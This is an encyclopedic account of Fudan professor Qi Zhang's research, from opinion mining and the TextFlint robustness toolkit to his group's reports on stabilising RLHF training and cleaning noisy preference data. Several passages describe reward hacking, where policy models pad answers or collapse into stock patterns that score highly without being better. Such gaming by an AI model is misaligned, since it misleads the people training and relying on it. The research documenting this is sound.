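# Qi Zhang of Fudan University: career and research on aligning language models

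## Education, Fudan appointment and research before 2023

Qi Zhang (张奇) is a professor of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai who specializes in natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to process human language. Since 2023 he has worked mostly on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. His most important work in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, is two technical reports from his group, both titled *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (2023 and 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a learned measure of human preference. Zhang and his colleague Tao Gui are the corresponding authors on both reports, a role that involves answering readers' questions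 and often goes to senior researchers. By 2023, Zhang had been publishing for about fifteen years on other topics, mainly how to extract facts and opinions from text and, later, how easily the software that does this fails.

Zhang received his first degree, in computer science and technology, from Shandong University in 2003. He was a research intern at the Bosch Research and Technology Center in Palo Alto, California, from January 2005 to January 2006. Fudan awarded him a doctorate in computer science in 2009, and he has worked in its School of Computer Science since April of that year, according to a biography on the Association for Computational Linguistics wiki. The school has since become the 计算与智能创新学院 (roughly, the College of Computing and Intelligent Innovation), the name used in *AI+教学研讨交流会内容摘要和嘉宾简介*, Fudan's programme for a meeting on AI in teaching. Zheng, a colleague of Zhang's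 in the NLP laboratory, gives the name in a slightly different word order and describes the college as the former School of Computer Science and Technology.

Qi Zhang is a common name, which can make his papers hard to identify. dblp, a bibliography of computing research, lists him as *Qi Zhang 0001* alongside 65 other researchers of the same name, two of them also at Fudan, one in mathematics and one in chemistry. His entry probably still includes some papers by other people. Two papers from 2024, one on mining audit logs and one on news recommendation, have no co-author from his group and may well be by namesakes. A few such errors matter little in an entry that had 229 conference papers and 18 journal articles by the spring of 2025. The attribution of his two best-documented early projects, on opinion mining and robustness testing, is secure because both papers give a Fudan address and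 include Xuanjing Huang, his most frequent co-author.

### The Fudan NLP group

Huang heads the laboratory. According to her home page, she received her own doctorate from Fudan in 1998, was a visiting scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst from 2008 to 2009, and sits on the ACL's executive committee. Webis' *Qi Zhang* lists 28 papers he published at information-retrieval venues from 2007 to 2020, and Huang co-wrote 27 of them.

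Fudan University lists seven teachers in the group. Huang, Xipeng Qiu and Zhang are full professors; Yaqian Zhou, Xiaoqing Zheng and Zhongyu Wei are associate professors; and Gui is a pre-tenured associate professor. Gui and Zhang first appear as co-authors in the Webis list in 2019, on three papers. One of them, with Gui as first author, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to suggest whom a Twitter user might want to mention in a post. The pair had therefore used the technique before they applied it to language models, though on a very different problem.

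Many of the group's papers have long author lists that end with Zhang, Gui and Huang. Computing laboratories commonly list supervisors last, so it is reasonable to guess that Zhang supervised much of this work, but author order alone doesn't show how much he contributed to any one paper.

### Opinion mining, 2009

Zhang's earliest papers were about search. In 2007 he was first author of Fudan's entry in the opinion-retrieval task of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Over the next decade he and Huang wrote about detecting near-duplicate pages, cleaning up text that mixes Chinese and English, and predicting which posts a social-media user will share.

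*Phrase Dependency Parsing for Opinion Mining* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) is typical of Zhang's research in this period. Its goal was to extract from product reviews the product features that reviewers comment on, the words that express their opinions, and the links between them. Yuanbin Wu was first author and Zhang second.

Linking opinion words to the product features they describe is the hard part. For example, a reviewer might recommend the Canon SD500 to anybody who wants a compact camera that takes good pictures. That sentence has two product features, the camera model and the pictures, and two opinion words, "recommend" and "good". Only two of the four possible pairings are right, because "recommend" applies to the camera and "good" to the pictures. Features also tend to be several words long. If a reviewer complains about "image color", a program that picks out only "image"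 or only "color" misses what the complaint is about.

The usual tool was a dependency parser, which turns a sentence into a tree that links each word to the word it modifies. Wu and colleagues thought single words were the wrong unit, so they built a tree of phrases instead. Their example is the sentence "We really enjoyed using the Canon PowerShot SD500."

1. An ordinary dependency parser puts "enjoyed" at the root. "We", "really" and "using" hang from it, "SD500" hangs from "using", and the other three words hang from "SD500".
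2. A shallow parser, which only cuts a sentence into phrases, returns "We", "really enjoyed using" and "the Canon PowerShot SD500".
3. The algorithm walks down the tree from the root and merges a word with its parent wherever both lie in the same phrase. "Really" and "using" go into one node with "enjoyed", and the camera's full name becomes another.
4. Three nodes remain. The camera is now the direct object of "really enjoyed using", a single step from the opinion, where the tree of words had "using" in between.

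If the two parsers disagree about a phrase, the algorithm follows the dependency parser.

The program then takes every noun phrase and verb phrase as a candidate product feature, because more than 98% of the features in the labelled reviews lay within a single such phrase. It drops candidates that look unlike the language of reviews for that kind of product. For opinion expressions, it uses a dictionary of 8,221 entries and keeps only those close to a product feature in the tree.

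To decide which candidates belong together, Wu and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that sorts new cases by their similarity to labelled ones. Here a case is the part of the tree that joins one feature to one opinion, so the method needs a measure of how alike two trees are. For trees T₁ and T₂ with roots R₁ and R₂ the measure is

K(T₁, T₂) = s(R₁, R₂) + K_in(R₁, R₂) + K_c(children of R₁, children of R₂),

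and it is zero if the roots fail a basic match, for example because one is a noun phrase and the other a verb phrase. The term s counts the finer traits that the roots share, such as the part of speech of the main word. K_in compares the words inside the two phrases, and K_c compares the branches below them. Earlier tree measures had no separate K_in. Keeping it apart means that the internal make-up of a long product name cannot swamp the comparison of the sentence's overall structure.

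The test data were about 6,900 sentences from Amazon and CNET reviews of eleven products, including phones, cameras, music players and a brand of diaper. Two annotators marked the links by hand. One found 3,595 and the other 3,745, and they agreed on 3,217, so more than a tenth of the links each annotator marked were not marked by the other.

The candidate stage found 85.5% of the true product features, but only 42.8% of what it returned was correct. For opinion expressions, the figures were 75.2% and 52.5%. Wu and colleagues accepted the low precision because a later stage could remove wrong candidates but not recover missing ones. The filter removed 72% of the candidate phrases, but it also removed 14.5% of the true features.

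The simplest rival method for finding links joined each feature to the nearest opinion word. On the diaper reviews, it found 78.8% of the true links, but fewer than one in four of the links it proposed were correct. On the phone reviews, a classifier with hand-picked clues, such as word distance and word order, found only 42.3% of the true links, though 69.5% of those it proposed were correct. Wu and colleagues concluded from their comparison that phrase trees help with the task. Their method depended on two parsers, a dictionary and a good deal of hand-labelled text, which was normal for 2009.

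### TextFlint, 2021

Twelve years later, neural networks did most of this work, and they scored higher than people on some standard tests. The test sentences, however, were of the same kind as the training sentences. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a software toolkit for testing how models perform when the sentences change a little. The paper has 34 authors, with Gui and Xiao Wang as joint first authors. Zhang was third author and one of three corresponding authors. All seven teachers now on the group's page took part.

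Most of TextFlint consists of transformations, rules that rewrite a test sentence and keep track of the right answer. It has 20 that work for any task and 60 for particular tasks. Some change characters to imitate typing or scanning errors, so that "camera" might become "camrea". Others swap a word for a synonym, expand a contraction, insert an adverb, or translate the text into another language and back. Users can also chain transformations, for instance by adding an adverb and then replacing the name of a person or place. Nearly all of these changes have little effect on a human reader, and TextFlint tests whether the same is true of a model.

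Transformations don't depend on the model being tested, so every model gets the same altered sentences and the scores are comparable. TextFlint also offers 16 adversarial attacks, which use the model's prediction scores to search for a change that makes it give a wrong answer. In addition, TextFlint can test a model on a subset of the unaltered data, such as the longest fifth of the sentences.

These tests are fair only if the altered text still makes sense and the recorded answer is still correct. A careless synonym can turn a sentence into nonsense, and a wrong answer is then no evidence of a flaw in the model. Gui and colleagues therefore had people rate the output of every transformation for plausibility and grammar, and used the ratings to attach a confidence score to each result. Automatic checks measure, among other things, how many words have changed and how close the new meaning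 is to the old.

The team used the toolkit to make 6,903 new test sets from 24 well-known datasets covering 12 tasks, then ran 95 models and systems on them in more than 67,000 evaluations. Almost every model did markedly worse on the new test sets. The accuracy of BERT, a Google language model that much of the field then built on, fell by more than 50% on some tasks, including named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text), natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and aspect-level sentiment classification (deciding whether a reviewer likes a particular feature of a product). The last of these is very close to the problem of 2009.

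Gui and colleagues overstated these results when they concluded that most experimental models are "almost unusable in real scenarios". Every sentence in a transformed test set is altered, and some of the alterations involve known weaknesses, whereas ordinary users write such sentences only some of the time. The results do show that a high score on a standard test can hide a dependence on surface details of the wording. The same concern applies to any model that learns from examples, including one that learns to judge answers.

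### After ChatGPT

Zhang kept up both lines of work alongside his research on LLMs after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. dblp lists four papers of his from 2024 on extracting information from PDFs, forms and similar documents, where a word's position on the page can matter as much as the word itself. One is a preprint by Chong Zhang, Qi Zhang and four others, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models*. It combines the two interests by examining how to test models that read text and page layout, based on the entities they are supposed to find. A Chong Zhang was also on the TextFlint team. Other papers of his from 2024 cover making LLMs more robust by phrasing instructions in the style of code, and removing bias from aspect-level sentiment classification.

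*Introduction to Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Gui and Huang, 2023), one of his two textbooks, drew on courses that Fudan had offered since 2003. Its 14 chapters are divided into three parts. The first covers words, syntax, meaning and language models, and the second covers applications such as information extraction, translation and sentiment analysis. The third covers robustness, which TextFlint also addressed, and interpretability.

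Zhang, Gui, Rui Zheng and Huang wrote the other book, *Large Language Models: From Theory to Practice*, in eight months. Their preview edition, *大规模语言模型*, is dated 10 September 2023. In the preface, which he signed, Zhang wrote that OpenAI had not published the details of how it built ChatGPT, and that the work required a command of machine learning and distributed computing that many NLP researchers lacked. He reported that papers on language models rose from less than 5% of submissions to EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, in 2022 to more than 20% in 2023. Even people with nearly thirty years in the field, he wrote, were struggling to keep up.

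The preview covers model architecture, training data, distributed training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, applications and evaluation. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists the book, dated 2024, as a reference for a course on language models and their uses in language learning and the humanities. The second edition, *Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025), is still organized around the four stages of building a large language model and also covers AI agents and models that handle more than text.

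### The four stages of training

Those four stages are the background to nearly everything Zhang's group has since published on alignment. Zhang's preface goes through them in order.

Pre-training comes first and costs the most. A network trains for several weeks on thousands of processors, learning to predict text from a collection of hundreds of billions or even trillions of words. It can then continue a piece of writing fluently, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question and may respond with more questions.

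Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to converse. Developers collect a much smaller set of prompts, each with an example of an ideal answer, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The difficulty is in deciding how many examples to use and understanding how different kinds of task affect one another. Imitation is also limited because somebody has to write each ideal answer, and a model that only copies good answers gets no direct signal about which of its own answers are bad.

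The remaining stages rely on people judging answers, which is easier than writing them. The SFT model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. A preference pair consists of two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score, with higher scores for the sort of answer people chose. If people consistently prefer a short, correct explanation of how vaccines work to a long and muddled one, the reward model should learn to score new explanations accordingly. Zhang said that the difficulties at this stage include deciding how widely one can trust such a model and building its training data.

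The next step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, now called the policy model, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It answers prompts from a collection of several hundred thousand, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. The method scales because no person needs to read the answers during this loop.

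It is also where the method is vulnerable. The policy model is trained to score well with the reward model, which only approximates what people want. In what researchers call reward hacking, the policy model earns high scores without giving answers that people judge to be better. For example, if the reward model has wrongly learned that longer answers are better, the policy model can raise its score by padding. Training is also difficult, and Zhang's preface lists unstable algorithms, many settings to tune and trouble getting the model to converge. The 2023 *Secrets of RLHF* report addressed that instability, and the 2024 report addressed mistakes in the preference pairs.

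## The 2023 report on making RLHF training stable

By mid-2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that RLHF could make language models more helpful and less harmful. Researchers elsewhere had little open code to work from, and every failed run wasted a lot of computing time. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied which details of the reinforcement learning stage keep it stable. They tested common variants of PPO and combined the best ones into a method they called PPO-max.

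The report came out in July 2023 with 27 authors. Three of them, Yuan Hua, Minghao Zhu and Haoran Huang, worked at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Rui Zheng, who also co-wrote the group's textbook on large language models, shares first authorship with Shihan Dou and Songyang Gao. The corresponding authors are Zheng, Dou, Gui and Zhang. The project's web page, *MOSS-RLHF*, lists Zheng, Dou, Gao and Gui as "Authors" and Zhang among the "Other authors". This suggests that Gui was closer to the daily work and that Zhang had a more supervisory role.

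The team also published its PPO code in a repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023). Between 12 and 14 July it added Chinese and English reward models, the English SFT model and the English policy model. It withheld the Chinese SFT model because of unspecified "limitations", so anyone repeating the Chinese experiments has to supply their own starting model. Later in 2023 the team presented a version of the work, *Delve into PPO*, as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The team announced in the repository that the paper had won the workshop's best paper award.

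MOSS-RLHF is different from MOSS, a chatbot that Fudan released on 20 February 2023. Xipeng Qiu led the chatbot project, and a doctoral student, Tianxiang Sun, was its main developer, according to Fudan University's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023). Qiu and Sun also co-wrote the RLHF report, but its experiments used models built on Meta's LLaMA, not the chatbot.

### One training step

Each step of PPO training involves four models.

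1. The policy model answers a batch of prompts, one token at a time.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The reference model, a copy of the SFT model that never changes, calculates how likely it would have been to produce the same tokens. The further the policy model's probabilities have moved from these, the more the algorithm deducts from the score.
4. The value model, or critic, predicts at every token how much reward the answer will earn. The algorithm uses these predictions and the actual reward to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better things went than the value model predicted.
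5. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It also corrects the value model.

The deduction in the third step is the KL penalty. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward after the penalty is

r_total = r(x, y) − η × KL(policy model, SFT model),

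where η sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward model gives an answer 1.0, η is 0.05 and the divergence is 4, the total is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are less reliable for answers unlike those.

The advantage of the token at position t is a weighted sum of the value model's errors from that point on:

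A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t.

V is the value model's prediction and r_t is any reward that arrives at that token. (The full formula also discounts future rewards, but language-model training usually omits this.) If the value model predicts 0.3 before a token and 0.5 after it, and no reward arrives, δ is 0.2. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate depends entirely on the value model's next prediction, so it is steady but reflects that model's mistakes. At 1, it depends on the reward the answer received, so it is unbiased but noisy. The Fudan team used 0.9.

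The last formula limits the size of each update. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy model divided by its probability before the update. PPO maximizes the average over all tokens of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside. Suppose that ρ is 1.5, ε is 0.2 and the advantage is 2. The unclipped product is 3.0 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the objective is 2.4. Once the token is 20% more likely than before, making it likelier still gains nothing. If the advantage is −2 instead, the products are −3.0 and −2.4, and the minimum is −3.0. PPO therefore applies the full penalty when the update has made a bad token more likely.

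Clipping compares the policy model with a recent version of itself, while the KL penalty compares it with the SFT model throughout training. Many small updates can therefore move the policy model far from the SFT model, even if clipping limits each one. Zheng and colleagues found that changing ε made little difference and that clipping did not stabilize training the way the KL penalty did. This fits earlier research, cited in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which showed that clipping does not bound the KL divergence.

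### Collapse while the reward rises

When the team ran ordinary PPO, the loss stabilized and the reward rose, as they should in a successful run. But human raters and GPT-4 did not judge the higher-scoring answers to be better. The policy model had converged on a few fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores, a form of reward hacking that Zheng and colleagues called pattern collapse.

The team looked for signs of the problem that could be detected without human raters, and found three. Answers became longer. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell because the policy model had come to assign very high probability to its stock phrases. The KL divergence from the SFT model also changed markedly as the policy model moved away from its starting point. The team recommended tracking these quantities instead of the reward and the loss.

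The reward models' errors help explain the long answers. The team trained the English model on 160,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. For the Chinese model, it hired annotators to label 39,000 pairs and kept some for testing. In the Chinese test pairs where the reward model disagreed most with people, it gave the higher score to a much longer answer, often one with invented facts. For example, one answer to a question about the gymnast Zou Kai correctly described him as an Olympic champion born in Sichuan in 1988. A longer answer, which scored much higher, said he was born in Hunan in 1981 and competed at the Sydney Olympics. The English reward model tended to give lower scores to answers that acknowledged a lack of information and higher scores to confident answers that were wrong.

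Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, may not reveal problems in a reward model. Both reward models trained for 1,000 steps, roughly one pass through the data, but their accuracy was already about as high after 200 steps as at the end. PPO nevertheless performed poorly when the team started it from the 200-step model. One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, whereas PPO also depends on the size of the scores.

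### What went into PPO-max

The team ran most of its comparisons on Chinese data with a model of 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The prompts comprised 20,000 that tested helpfulness and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. PPO-max combines these choices:

- It normalizes rewards by subtracting their recent average and dividing by their standard deviation, then caps extreme values. If recent scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 5 becomes 3 before the cap. This steadied training, but on its own it seemed only to delay collapse.
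- It applies the KL penalty at every token. Among the limits the team tested, only this penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy model for keeping its choices varied, gave lasting stability.
- It starts the value model as a copy of the reward model and trains it alone before PPO begins. A reward model learns to score whole answers, while a value model has to make a prediction at every token, so the extra training improves the first advantage estimates.
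- It keeps only a small store of past answers, since answers from an outdated policy model can give misleading advantages.
- It limits the size of the gradients, the signals that tell a network how to change, so that noisy data cannot cause a sudden jump. The team saw little difference between settings here and kept what was already common practice.
- It also clips the value model's loss, to restrain sudden changes in its predictions.
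- It mixes some ordinary pre-training text into the updates, as OpenAI had done with its earlier model InstructGPT, so that the policy model keeps more of its general language skills.

The KL penalty was the most important of these. Anthropic had used a coefficient of only 0.001 and seen no significant effect. The Fudan team used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for long runs. A weaker penalty allowed higher rewards and more drift, which is not an improvement if the reward is unreliable. The entropy bonus could keep training as stable as the penalty did, but some runs failed when one threshold changed by only 10%, so the team advised against it.

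The team also tried skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and applying PPO directly to a pre-trained model, but the model's language ability deteriorated badly. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps when it started from an SFT model and used the full PPO-max recipe.

### Results

Human raters compared answers from the RLHF models and the SFT models they started from, using prompts that neither had seen in training. Raters preferred the RLHF model on 62% of the English harmlessness prompts and the SFT model on 5%; the rest were ties. The margin on helpfulness was much smaller, 44% to 30%. Raters also preferred the Chinese RLHF model to its SFT model on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and GPT-4's judgements were broadly similar.

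In one example, a user asked for a scam to use on old people. The SFT model gave a step-by-step scheme using a fake charity, while the RLHF model refused and explained why. These comparisons are good evidence that RLHF improved the SFT models, especially on safety, but weaker evidence for the individual parts of PPO-max, because the final evaluation did not include models trained with other versions of PPO. The evidence for those parts comes mostly from training curves.

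Zheng and colleagues compared their models with ChatGPT only on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the only judge, and concluded that their models "still lag behind". These results do not support the statement in their introduction that the models' alignment was "comparable" to ChatGPT's. RLHF did narrow the gap, reducing the English model's losses to ChatGPT from 45% of prompts to 24% and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%.

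RLHF also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Mixing in pre-training text during RLHF made the drop smaller. In the C-Eval comparison, the team treats the version with this text as a separate method, PPO-ptx, even though its description of PPO-max includes the text. The score labelled PPO-max therefore seems to come from a run without it.

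The team acknowledged several limitations. It had worked mainly with 7-billion-parameter models and had not studied how the results change with model size or the amount of data. It considered its preference data too limited for a full evaluation of the reward models and had used few standard benchmarks. It had prioritized stability over the best final performance, and had no measure that could predict during training how good the finished model would be.

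### PPO and PPO-max since 2023

The report's main conclusion about RLHF has held up well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the KL penalty as the safeguard that stops the policy model from exploiting the reward model at the expense of human preferences. Srivastava and Aggarwal, in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), credit the Fudan team with showing why such limits matter and describe PPO-max as a more stable variant of PPO. The PPO set-up in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) still includes a KL penalty at each token and a clipped value loss.

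PPO is less dominant than it was. Srivastava and Aggarwal call it the predominant method for RLHF, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say it dominated early large-scale systems and treat it as an important baseline today. They give three drawbacks: it depends on a good reward model, the KL penalty is hard to tune, and training is expensive. Memory is a large part of the expense, since the four models together can need almost four times as much as the policy model alone.

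The hardest test of the Fudan recipe came from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and no learned reward model is needed. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance found that ordinary PPO failed when models had to reason at length. They traced part of the failure to starting the value model from a reward model, a practice for which they cited the Fudan report. A reward model gives low scores to unfinished answers. When it serves as the value model, its predictions rise as the answer goes on, so early tokens appear better than they are. Training then favours those tokens and the answers get shorter, whereas in the Fudan team's collapse they got longer.

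The other problem was the setting λ. When λ is 0.95, a common choice, the signal from the final reward shrinks by 5% with each earlier token, so less than 1% remains after 100 tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained the value model in advance on answers from a fixed policy model, and set λ to 1 for the value model only. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, the score rose from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 41.9%. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model and instead compares answers to the same prompt, reached 35.8%.

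PPO-max already trained the value model in advance, so these results support that choice as much as they challenge the value model's starting point. The Fudan team had found that the starting point barely affected the final outcome in ordinary dialogue. With much longer answers, preparing the value model became essential. Yuan and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, arguing that a model can't exploit a rule-based checker the way it can a learned reward model. The Fudan finding about the penalty therefore applies to RLHF, but not to all reinforcement learning with language models.

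Researchers still disagree about whether a value model is worth using. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization* describes GRPO as standard for reasoning tasks. However, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *S3AC* that a carefully pre-trained value model beat a modern version of GRPO on average in all four models they tested. In the largest, which has 397 billion parameters, the average score rose from 85.1 to 87.3. Each training step took 27–40% longer. They discuss Yuan and colleagues and another recent paper as precedents for pre-training a value model, but not the Fudan report.

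Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, found that GRPO did better than a method with a value model on reasoning, but worse on tasks that involve several rounds of action. They did not pre-train their value model, which may explain why their reasoning result differs from that of Shen and colleagues. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports stable training on such multi-step tasks without a value model, but says that one can help identify which steps deserve credit.

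Several of the report's authors, including Rui Zheng, Dou, Gao and Gui but not Zhang, have since proposed a compromise. Their method, *EVPO* (2026), checks at each training step how well the value model's predictions match the rewards. It uses the predictions when they reduce noise in the advantages, and a simple average over the batch when they would add noise. EVPO outperformed both PPO and GRPO on four tasks in planning, multi-step action and mathematics, but the value model has to stay in memory even when it isn't being used.

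## The 2024 report on errors in human preference data

The 2023 report was about keeping PPO stable when the reward model is imperfect. Six months later, the team studied the reward model itself in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). Binghai Wang and Rui Zheng are the first two of its 27 authors, who include researchers from Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. Zhang and Gui are again corresponding authors.

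Two shorter papers from later in 2024 develop the two halves of the work. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) refines the part on faulty data, and Zhang and Gui are again the corresponding authors. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method for unfamiliar answers, with Zhang as a co-author and Gui as corresponding author.

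The report's two halves address two problems. First, some of the preference pairs that a reward model learns from are labeled wrongly, or contain answers so close in quality that the label means little. Wang and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that crowdworkers agree with one another only about 60% to 70% of the time. Second, a reward model learns from one set of answers and then must score different ones. PPO makes this worse because the policy model's answers keep changing as it trains.

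### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers the chosen answer:

P(chosen preferred) = e^r_c / (e^r_c + e^r_r) = σ(r_c − r_r), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, r_c − r_r. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of −2 gives 12%.

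Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r).

The loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 2.13 at a gap of −2, so it is largest when the model scores the answer labeled worse much higher than the other. This is useful if the label is right, but if it is wrong, training strongly pushes a model that ranked the answers correctly toward the wrong ranking.

### Ten models vote on each pair

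To find the bad labels, the team trained ten reward models on the same pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, shuffling the order for each. Every model then scored both answers in every pair. The gap between the two scores, averaged over the ten models, is the pair's preference strength, μ. The standard deviation of the ten gaps measures how much the models differ.

In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. The mean strength is −5.86, which the logistic function converts to a 0.3% chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer, so the label is almost certainly a mistake. In another pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and both answers are short questions about what the user has in mind. The strength is 0.0027, or 50.07%, which means the models score the two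 answers almost equally. In a third, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen answer refuses and the rejected one supplies an address, and the strength is 9.16, or 99.99%.

About 25% of the training pairs had a mean strength below zero, even though all ten models had trained on these pairs and their labels. Many of the negative values are close to zero, so this doesn't show that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

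The team checked the reward models' votes against GPT-4's labels on a separate validation set. They sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward models supported the original label, then divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 16.4% of pairs in the weakest group, 54.4% in the group with strength nearest zero and 95.6% in the strongest group.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the weak pairs do any harm. They sorted the training pairs by strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths had below 50% accuracy on the validation set, which is worse than chance, and those trained on the next two had about 50%. The rest of the data helped, but the strongest tenth was not the best because its pairs were so easy that the model overfitted, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new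 ones.

These results are good evidence that preference strength identifies bad labels. The ten votes are not independent, though, because the models share their training data, and a bias learned from it would affect them all. For example, if the models learned the bias towards long answers seen in 2023, a pair in which the annotator rightly chose a short answer over a long, false one could receive a negative strength. GPT-4's agreement is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4 may also favour long answers.

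On 15 January 2024, the team added the reward-model training code and the annotated data to *MOSS-RLHF*, the repository for the 2023 code. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* describes 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs, with each model's score for each answer. Only the validation pairs have GPT-4's labels.

### Flipping, smoothing and margins

The simplest repair is label flipping, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs with the lowest strength. When the team flipped the weakest 20% and trained a reward model on them alone, it did about as well as one trained on normal data. The pairs therefore contained useful information but had the wrong answer marked as chosen.

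Label smoothing is more cautious. It treats a label as probably right and leaves some weight, α, on the possibility that it is wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p),

where p is the Bradley–Terry probability. With α at 0.2, the loss is lowest when p is 0.8, a gap of about 1.4 between the scores. The ordinary loss has no such resting point and always falls a little further if the gap grows. Setting α to 1 is the same as flipping the label. Applied to the weakest 10% of the data, both flipping and smoothing made accuracy rise faster and stay stable, because the model no longer overfitted to the errors.

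The adaptive margin is meant to make better use of clear preferences. Meta had used a margin in training its Llama 2 models, with the loss

−log σ(r_c − r_r − m),

where m is larger if annotators rated one answer as much better. The Fudan team used the preference strength μ as the margin. For a pair with a gap of 1, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. A margin of −3, for a suspect pair, lowers the loss to 0.02 and leaves the pair with hardly any influence.

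The formula in Part II and the later paper puts μ outside the logistic function, which is almost certainly a misprint. Because μ is fixed for any given pair, putting it there would change the value of the loss but not what the model learns. Wang and colleagues explain that larger margins lead to larger differences between the scores, which is true only if the margin is inside the function, as in Meta's version.

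The margin improved reward models on every kind of data, but they still learned wrong labels, and their accuracy could still fall late in training. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the fixes into one method. It trains a single new reward model, replacing each label with σ(μ), the probability implied by the average of the ten earlier models. For the question about studying, the target is 0.003 instead of 1, which effectively flips the label. For the running routine, it is about 0.5, so the model learns to score the two answers about equally.

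### What the repairs achieved

On HH-RLHF, the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell, even on validation pairs whose labels GPT-4 had checked. Accuracy held steady for models trained with flipping or with the merged method.

To test whether better reward models produce better chatbots, the team ran PPO with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with those of ordinary RLHF. In both the report and the later paper, the gains were clearer on harmlessness than on helpfulness. The table gives the figures from Wang and colleagues, who used 100 prompts for each test. The last two columns are for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions. Ordinary RLHF scores 50 on it by definition and averages 338 tokens per answer.

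| Method | Harmlessness, wins–losses | Helpfulness, wins–losses | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 55.2 | 364 |
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 53.8 | 356 |
| Flipping, then margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 52.0 | 366 |
| Merged method | 69–7 | 24–16 | 55.3 | 386 |

The harmlessness gains from the three methods that correct labels are far too large to be due to chance. On helpfulness, two of the four methods won as often as they lost. The merged method won 24 comparisons and lost 16, which could easily be chance because the other 60 were ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels for harmful prompts contained more errors, and that learning to be harmless may conflict with learning to be helpful.

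The Arena-Hard gains are hard to interpret because all four methods also made answers 5% to 14% longer, and length affects how language models judge answers. In *Lecture 9* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that developers exploited this so heavily that two popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length. The Fudan team did have people repeat its evaluation, and they largely agreed with GPT-4. The team also acknowledged that it had tested only 7-billion-parameter models, that no clean set of human preferences existed to test against, and that training ten reward models is expensive.

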